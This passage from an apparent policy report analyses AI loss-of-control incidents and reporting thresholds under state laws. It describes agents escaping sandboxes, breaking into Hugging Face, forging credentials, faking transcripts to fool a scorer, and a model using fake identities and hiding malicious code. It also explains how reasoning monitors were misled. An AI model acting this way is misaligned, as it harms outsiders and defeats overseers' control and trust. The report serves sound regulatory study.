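| A chatbot gets round a guardrail once | Seconds | None | None | None | 0 |
| A warehouse robot ignores a stop command and bruises a worker | Seconds | None | None | Someone cuts the power | 1 |
| An agent spends a day on another company's server | One day | None | Another company's files | One command | 0 |
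| A model copies its weights to a server nobody can find | Still continuing | At least one | An outside computer | Unknown, perhaps unlimited | 0 |

The robot ranks first by number of injuries, and the other three tie. The other measures mostly rank the lost copy first and the agent second, with the chatbot and the robot near the bottom. That order is much more useful to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

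Each measure also has weaknesses. Investigators can usually work out the duration if the logs survive, but the duration depends heavily on how quickly somebody noticed, and a fast agent can do more in a minute than a slow one does in a week. The total number of agents can also mislead, because one command might stop 1,000 agents in the developer's own data center, while a single copy on an unknown machine could keep running for years. It would be better to count only the copies that nobody can stop.

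An agent's level of access is probably the best guide to what could happen next. Legislators could rank these levels in advance, from the developer's test machines, through the rest of the developer's network and other people's computers, to systems that run physical equipment. However, an investigator may not know how important a computer is, or whether the agent used its access.

Measuring loss of control by the cost of regaining it is closest to the Safety Report's definition, but that definition doesn't specify how much is "extremely costly". The full cost may be unknown until the recovery is over, and it depends on how well people have prepared. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that better security, such as physical shutdown controls for energy systems, could make recovery extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. The same escape might therefore receive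 a lower grade in a well-prepared country. Grading this way makes sense when officials are choosing an emergency response, but not when they are comparing how dangerous two models are.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that different measures can give very different results for the same incident. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate and compromised parts of both companies' systems between May and July 2026. The incident was serious when measured by its duration and the agents' access. It seems much less serious when measured by the effort needed to regain control, because people did stop the agents. The panel cautions, however, that stopping them does not show that humans will keep control of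 more capable agents.

The measures should probably be recorded separately, because adding them into one score would require someone to decide how many days outside human control are as bad as one lost copy. A regulator could instead grade each measure and use the highest grade, starting with access and unstoppable copies because investigators are likely to know those first.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, based on the pattern of incidents. At Level 1, signs of trouble such as deception or self-preservation appear only in research. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, and the first measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs on a large scale. A government using this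 scale would get three levels of warning before harm became a criterion. But the levels mostly describe the overall situation, so they would not settle whether a company should report a single escape.

### A small chance of many deaths

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that its model will evade control and kill 10,000 people in a single incident. The expected number of deaths is 10. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

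The statutory threshold of 50 deaths applies to a single incident, not to an average over everything that might happen. An incident that kills 10,000 people is far above it, even if its low probability brings the expected deaths down to 10. The open question is whether a 0.1% chance is "material", which the statute does not define.

By contrast, a 50% chance of an accident that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not qualify, although it gives 20 expected deaths, twice as many. The threshold can therefore require a developer to plan for the risk with fewer expected deaths but not the one with more. This is defensible if ordinary safety law deals adequately with smaller accidents and very large ones cause additional damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

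American securities law offers one way to interpret "material". In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court that took the same approach to AI might well find a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths material, but not a 0.1% chance of 51 deaths. But *Basic* was about what investors would want to know, so a court might not follow it here.

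A probability also has to be stated over a period of time. A 0.1% chance each year becomes a chance of about 1% over ten years, so a developer could make almost any risk look immaterial by assessing it over a short enough time.

The estimate would be very uncertain. If the chance could be anywhere between 0.01% and 1%, the expected deaths would range from 1 to 100. Research does not yet reduce this uncertainty much. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use, and all of them concerned systems available by mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Bengio and colleagues also found it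 difficult to determine when a model is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory.

Waiting for deaths would not solve this problem, because even if the 0.1% estimate were exactly right, nobody would die in 999 of every 1,000 such cases.

### What a harmless escape can reveal

An escape that hurts nobody can still change the estimate. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a new model has a 1% chance of having a tendency to evade control. A model with that tendency has a 50% chance of escaping during testing, while one without it has a 5% chance of escaping anyway, perhaps because someone misconfigured the sandbox.

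Among 10,000 such models, 100 would tend to evade control, and 50 of those would escape. Of the other 9,900, 495 would escape. So 50 of the 545 escapes, or about 9%, would involve a model that tends to evade control. A single escape therefore raises the probability that a model has this tendency from 1% to about 9%.

There is still a 91% chance that this model has no such tendency, so a government that banned every model that escaped would usually be wrong about the model's tendencies. An escape is too weak a basis for a ban or a heavy penalty, but the ninefold increase in the probability of such a tendency easily justifies a report and an investigation.

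The calculation does not depend on whether anyone was hurt. An injury would matter as evidence only if it were more likely with one kind of model than the other. If the injury depended only on which computer the agent happened to reach, it would make the event worse without changing the probability. If one escape in 100 injured someone in this way, a regulator that received reports only of injuries would miss 99% of the escapes, although these would be as good evidence about the model as the ones reported.

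The circumstances of the escape matter much more. If the sandbox was so insecure that even an ordinary model had a 25% chance of getting out, the same escape would raise the probability to only about 2%. A second escape under the original assumptions would raise it from 9% to about 50% if the two had unrelated causes. If both agents used the same misconfigured connection, the second escape would raise it much less.

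People will disagree about the starting figure of 1%. A developer that began at 0.01% would reach only about 0.1% after one escape. But the probability rises almost tenfold in both cases, because an escape is ten times as likely if the model tends to evade control as it is if the model does not. Investigators can examine that ratio by looking at how the agent escaped, even if they never agree on the starting figure.

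To combine the two examples, suppose a model that tends to evade control has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, and other models have none. Before the escape, the chance of the disaster is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, which gives the original 10 expected deaths. After the escape, it is about 0.9%, which gives about 92 expected deaths. California would not normally require a report of the escape, even though it revealed the higher risk.

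## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the state reporting laws

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems without physically hurting anyone. California's reporting law had been in force since January, and a state official said the event fell below its threshold. New York's and Illinois's matching laws don't take effect until January 2027.

### From the first notes to the public announcement

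The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but all of them could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on that service in May, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service. The next day, staff traced a security alert to the ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the service had crashed, OpenAI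 discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed testing on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again on July 8, and the next day one exploited further weaknesses in the service to get past OpenAI's network controls. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. By the end of July 11 agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and puts the agents' time inside the company's systems at roughly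 two and a half days.

OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. The agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response.

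Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. Hugging Face's security staff, alerted by an AI-assisted detection system, cut off the agents' access on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16 and said that the company had told law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking its systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21, 13 days after the agents had reached the internet.

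### The three kinds of incident that require harm

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares these events with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws. It concludes that three did not apply because each requires a kind of harm that had not occurred.

The first, which concerns unauthorized access to model weights, requires death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured, so it would not have applied even if the agents had copied the weights of all OpenAI's models.

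The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The break-in closely fits the events listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents arguably evaded their developer's control. But it doesn't meet the size threshold, since the known costs, such as rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, are far below $1 billion. Even on a looser reading that counts any harm from an event that threatened a catastrophe, someone would have to show that this attack could foreseeably have done damage on that scale.

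The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the injury requirement determines whether the break-in qualifies. The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 also covered loss of control that caused any damage to property, including intangible property. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines that the agents had compromised.

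OpenAI might still have disputed that it had lost control. At a hearing of two California Assembly committees on August 10, its witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, he said the company considers whether a model was working toward its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. Both factors could favor OpenAI, because the agents were trying to pass their test and people eventually stopped them. The first factor seems a poor guide, because an agent can pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody would have allowed. Lindsay declined to classify the event legally while the investigation continued.

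### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth kind of incident, deception, requires no injury. But the model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found some uncertainty about every element.

Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every means available. A month later, METR's report supplied some of the missing evidence by showing that agents had developed a way to make their records show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained results faked in this way. All the fakes METR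 found were small tests of the technique, but it could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned fooling the automated scorer, not people. A lawyer for OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents used no deception "against the frontier developer". That argument is fairly weak, because OpenAI relies on the scorer to learn what its models can do, so a model that fools the scorer also misleads OpenAI. It is harder to show that the agents meant to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", since a scorer grades work and does not restrain anyone. The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. This mistake should not matter, because the clause does not require the deceptive techniques to succeed.

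The evidence that the agents subverted a control is stronger. OpenAI reports that they forged administrator credentials, which its package service accepted. A credential check is plainly a control, and presenting forged credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense. But a court might regard this as hacking software rather than deceiving a company. Forging credentials is also closer to the behavior that a hacking test is designed to elicit, so OpenAI would have a better claim to the exemption for evaluations.

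Arnold and Llerena thought that the last element, increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Greater skill at hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in AI, and the break-in caused limited financial loss, far short of mass casualties. The wording also requires the deception itself to demonstrate the risk. OpenAI could therefore accept that the attack as a whole revealed a dangerous ability, but deny that a few faked test results revealed anything about catastrophic risk.

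A developer has to report only if every element of the clause is present. If its lawyers are 70% confident that each of three elements is present, and their doubts are unrelated, they would be only about 34% confident that the clause applies. They might reasonably advise against reporting.

California's 15-day deadline adds to the problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the deadline would have fallen on August 4, but METR's investigators first arrived on July 29 and published their findings on August 26. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full inquiry into such an incident, including whether the agents took steps to deceive people, could take weeks or months. The 15 days may begin only when the developer finds evidence of deception, but then a developer that doesn't look for such evidence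 would have no deadline.

### The exemption for evaluations

Some news coverage gave a different reason why OpenAI did not have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

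The law exempts evaluations only in its deception clause, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. If an agent escaped during any kind of test and injured a hospital patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control. ExploitGym was designed to test whether agents could attack the software assigned to them. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exemption because, as far as they knew, ExploitGym's designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company.

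The mistake matters because it suggests the wrong remedy, which is to delete the exemption. Even without the exemption, OpenAI would have had good arguments that it owed no report, because nobody was injured and the link to catastrophic risk is doubtful. Deleting it would mostly add reports from developers that deliberately test whether their models deceive them, which the state should want them to do.

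### What the state said

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its online portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He had said earlier that the state's information came from voluntary disclosures and that his office had since briefed developers on their reporting obligations.

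Snow did not say which threshold he meant, but he was referring back to remarks by Bauer-Kahan, who had said that loss of control under the law requires a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, whereas a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person. The confusion does not change the result here, because nobody was injured. But neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan discussed the deception clause, the only one that could have applied. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out, listing only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow's statement is therefore good evidence of how the office treated the break-in, but weak evidence of what the deception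 clause means.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for an ordinary theft of customers' passwords, but much less convincing here, because the company's own models carried out the attack.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right that the break-in matched the bill's list of events, since the agents did things no user had requested and the technical controls had failed. But SB 1047 also required the event to increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. New York's original bill, which required only evidence of an increased risk, would have been easier to apply.

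The break-in provides real dates for comparing other reporting triggers. For each event, the table below shows when OpenAI's staff first noticed it and when a report would have been due if the law had required one.

| Possible trigger | First noticed at OpenAI | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets internet access it should not have | About May 26 | About May 29 | About June 10 |
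| An agent takes administrator control of one of the developer's own systems | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |
| A loss of control injures someone | Never | No report | No report |

The first trigger would have led to a report at least a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. The second would have led to one three days before the attack began, but only with the shorter deadline that New York and Illinois chose. The third would have led to a report later than OpenAI's voluntary announcement, but it would also have applied to a company that preferred to stay silent.

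To file an early report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and why it mattered, though the report would not have stopped the tests by itself. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages to one another. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

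The first trigger would also be the hardest to manage. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this one set of experiments, so a law that required a separate report for every forbidden connection could produce more reports than the state could handle. Legislators could avoid that by letting a developer send one report for all the connections that used the same flaw.

### A trigger based on what an event reveals

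Arnold and Llerena object to making a developer establish difficult facts before it has to report an event. Without an investigation, the developer may be unable to tell whether an agent deceived it or whether the event points to greater danger. They argue that the purpose of a report is to produce that information, so the law should not require it in advance. The evidence of faked records supports their argument, because it became public only after OpenAI voluntarily gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts.

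Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting on which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest three signs of such information: it is unexpected, it indicates advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it reveals a failure of safety or security. Loss of control and deception would each be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Because these reports would be brief and confidential, they think the category can be wide. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures, and give an agency the power to adjust the list and investigate after a serious event.

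The Hugging Face break-in shows all three signs. OpenAI called it unprecedented, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called it a major warning shot. It demonstrated advanced hacking and exposed failures in containment and monitoring. A developer would not have to determine whether the agents had deceived anyone, or wait to see whether someone got hurt.

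Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that news of the break-in had led the company to review about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems after a vendor mistakenly left internet access open. A harm trigger would have required none of these reports, and Anthropic might not have checked its logs without OpenAI's announcement.

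The proposal is less clear about whose understanding has to change. Suppose a developer's private tests have made it 90% sure that its model can break into a well-defended company unaided, while officials put the chance at 20%. If the model then does it, the developer learns little and the officials learn a great deal. The trigger should therefore depend on what officials and the public know. If it depended on the developer's own expectations, a company could avoid reporting by predicting every disaster in advance. But the developer has to decide whether to report, and it may not know what officials and the public believe.

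A developer can also fail to see why an event is important. OpenAI's staff saw the June 27 alert and let the test continue. If the law had required them to judge that day whether the agents' behavior would change the public's understanding of AI risk, they might well have said no. It is much easier to tell whether an agent has taken administrator control of a system without permission, and the staff knew the answer to that by July 5.

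The test also makes reporting depend on the order of events, because the tenth break-in by an AI agent is no longer astonishing, although its victim may suffer as much as the first. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will become less important to report once people understand them. Dropping those reports would save effort, but a regulator needs them to know whether the events are becoming more common. If companies had stopped reporting ordinary refinery leaks, the American oil industry could not show that leaks have declined.

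Penalties would also be difficult to apply, because a court would have to decide after the event whether a company should have known that something would surprise other people. Agency rules could make the duty clearer, as Arnold and Llerena intend, but the delays to the federal cyber incident rules show how long an agency can take to settle a definition.

The information test would probably work better as a guide for writing the list of reportable events than as a question each developer must answer under threat of a fine. Legislators could start with a few events, such as an agent entering another company's systems or taking over its developer's systems, that staff can recognize without judging whether the agent was deceptive or might cause a catastrophe. The agency could then add events that had surprised it and remove those it no longer learned from. Developers could report other surprises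 voluntarily, without a penalty for misjudging them.

Even a good reporting trigger would achieve little if the reports lacked detail. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, while Arnold and Llerena want to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI and METR have since answered much of this, but only because OpenAI chose to cooperate. METR had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and no outsider has published a comparable review of that question. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the break-in.

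## What evidence can show that control was lost

When a loss of control hurts nobody, a regulator applying the state laws might have to establish up to five things, depending on the clause:

- the model acted outside its permission;
- it evaded control and did not merely malfunction;
- it deceived its developer;
- nobody had designed the test to elicit this behavior;
- the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

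Investigators can often settle the first from activity logs within hours. Evasion and deception are much harder to prove, because they depend partly on how the model understood its situation. An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 illustrates the difference.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI ran a capture-the-flag test, in which an AI agent has to get a protected piece of data out of a simulated network, 122 times with seven models. To measure the agents' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports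 that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real software project on GitHub and created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

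The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

### Whether the agent had permission

The logs showed what the agent did, but not exactly what it was allowed to do. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. A developer could therefore argue that nobody had forbidden the attack.

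That argument fails if the legal test is whether the target's owner gave permission. AISI could not authorize an attack on a stranger's project, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service.

Breakouts by Anthropic's models raise the same problem. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the prompts said that the models had no internet access, but the tests' supplier had left it open by mistake. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The table draws on Anthropic's September assessment.

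| Model | What it did | How it described the target in its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's live database | Simulated |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Simulated, until it realized that they were real and stopped |
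| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |

In August, Meta disclosed a problem with an outside company's cyber test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. According to a Reuters report cited in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model had hacked another company.

### Evasion or malfunction

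The AISI logs contain some evidence of evasion. The agent used Tor to get past network restrictions on GitHub, and it hid its actions when someone challenged it. But it did not try to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems, and it stopped when AISI ended the run. The evidence that it evaded Anthropic's or AISI's control is therefore weak, although the evidence that it attacked outsiders is strong.

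Replaying an agent's run can help to rule out an innocent mistake. If the agent attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

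The researchers either let the model continue from each version, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate with that section could be from about 3% to 31%.

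Anthropic had found a similar pattern when it replayed the PyPI run. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the rate at which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet always stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

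Mythos 5 therefore mostly followed explicit and recent instructions, while evidence that it could hurt someone had little effect on its behavior. That looks more like recklessness than evasion, so Anthropic would have a reasonable defense under a law that required the model to have evaded control. The defense would be much weaker under the European code's definition, because people cannot "reliably direct" a model that often disregards an instruction given three turns earlier.

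### Whether the model knew that its targets were real

These replays test what Mythos 5 would have done with better information, not what it knew in July. In the original run, the agent's own summary described real people as simulated. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The October study makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in their answers. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have justified continuing. Mythos 5 also used more of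 them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

In its September study, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the PyPI run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none.

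Mythos 5 could probably have recognized that its targets were real, but its reasoning was biased toward whatever let it finish the task. This does not prove that it knew they were real when it acted. Asking a model a question can draw its attention to something it had not been considering, and the question's wording can also affect the results. Three of the other models that AISI tested often attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed, but they showed little or no such inconsistency when asked whether the maintainer was real. In replays where models attacked, they had considered harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

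### Deception, and the reliability of written reasoning

Mythos 5 deceived people during the AISI test, and Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). But the deception clause in the state laws covers only deception of the frontier developer, and the model used its fake identities against outsiders. Even a lie to AISI, which ran the test, might not have counted, because Anthropic developed the model. This gap matters more as developers give outside testers a larger role.

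A model's biased reasoning might mislead its developer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the targets as simulated. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was sincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private and 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Tools that Anthropic used to interpret the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but such tools can produce false explanations. If the law requires awareness for deception, this evidence does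 not yet prove deception.

Early conclusions can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied only on "what Claude said it believed". AISI published its replay study 87 days after discovering its own incident, long after California's 15-day deadline would have passed.

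Written reasoning is also an incomplete record because, as Anthropic acknowledges, models do not always write down everything that affects what they do. Training can make this worse if a developer penalizes a model for writing about taking shortcuts, since the model may learn to stop mentioning them without taking fewer.

AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to do so. A written plan to deceive is still strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one is becoming weaker evidence that the model did not deceive anyone. If a law requires reporting only when there is proof of deception, a developer whose models reveal little in their reasoning will find it easier to avoid reporting.

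Legislators could make deception easier to prove by defining it through acts that leave records, such as altering a log, forging a credential or using a false identity. An investigator would still have to rule out ordinary errors. A model that misreports a test result may have misread it, although a false identity is hard to create by accident.

### The purpose of the test and the risk of catastrophe

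The purpose of a test is easier to prove, as long as the testers wrote down their plan beforehand. AISI designed its July test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior would not apply. The exemption depends on the designers' purpose, so whether the model thought it was in a simulation doesn't matter.

Later, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would attack outsiders during a hacking challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues report the results, which are some of the best evidence about risk. Even so, there would be a much stronger case for applying the exemption to deception in those scenarios.

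| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might therefore attack more often.

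The low rates for newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret, since these models may have behaved better because they recognized the test. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence that training explains it, because more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

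High rates can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. AISI still recommends treating harmful behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this in real use too, and OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so the incidents showed a greater risk than it had previously assessed. It is much harder to show that the added risk included catastrophes as large as those in California's definition. An investigator would have to explain how a model that attacked one software project could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That explanation is possible, because malicious code in widely used software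 can reach hospitals and power companies, but none of the replays tested it.

### Tests that look only at the boundary

A law could avoid most of these questions by asking only which boundary the agent crossed. The result would depend heavily on the boundary.

| Legal test | Main evidence | AISI incident, worst run | Anthropic's PyPI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped its sandbox | Network logs and sandbox settings | No | Arguable, because the internet was open by mistake |
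| The agent entered an outsider's system without permission | Logs from both sides | No, the maintainer refused the code | Yes |
| The agent tried to get malicious code onto an outsider's system | The agent's logs and the code | Yes | Yes |
| The model deceived its developer | Logs, written reasoning, replays and questioning | Probably not | Unproven |
| The loss of control injured someone | Medical and other records | No | No |

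The first two tests, though the most obvious, would both miss the AISI attack. GitHub lets people propose changes to strangers' projects, so the agent did not need to break in. A list of reportable events should therefore include serious attempts, because otherwise a developer's duty to report may depend on how careful a stranger was.

For its 100 scenarios, AISI divided an attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. The first two stages have no effect outside the test, but creating a fake identity does. A rule could apply at that stage, but it would need to exclude an agent that opens an ordinary account to download a tool. It could exclude most such cases by requiring that the agent try to mislead someone into running or approving code.

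Boundary tests would treat Mythos 5 and Anthropic's internal research model alike, although the research model stopped when it realized that its targets were real. This is reasonable for reporting, because the model continued its attack on most attempts when Anthropic replayed that run, so it may have stopped only by luck. Fines, however, should depend on what the developer knew and what precautions it took.

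Logs have limits too. Anthropic did not find its January breakout until August, and AISI's December report found that when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Developers would need to keep complete logs and, before each run, list the systems the agent may use. Staff can still check that list much faster than they can determine a model's beliefs.

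Outside investigators could examine those beliefs after the first report. This would be particularly useful here because AISI and Anthropic have each been investigating failures they were partly responsible for. Both arranged for METR to conduct an independent review. Anthropic's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days METR spent at OpenAI. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

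## Federal bills and proposed amendments, 2025 to 2026

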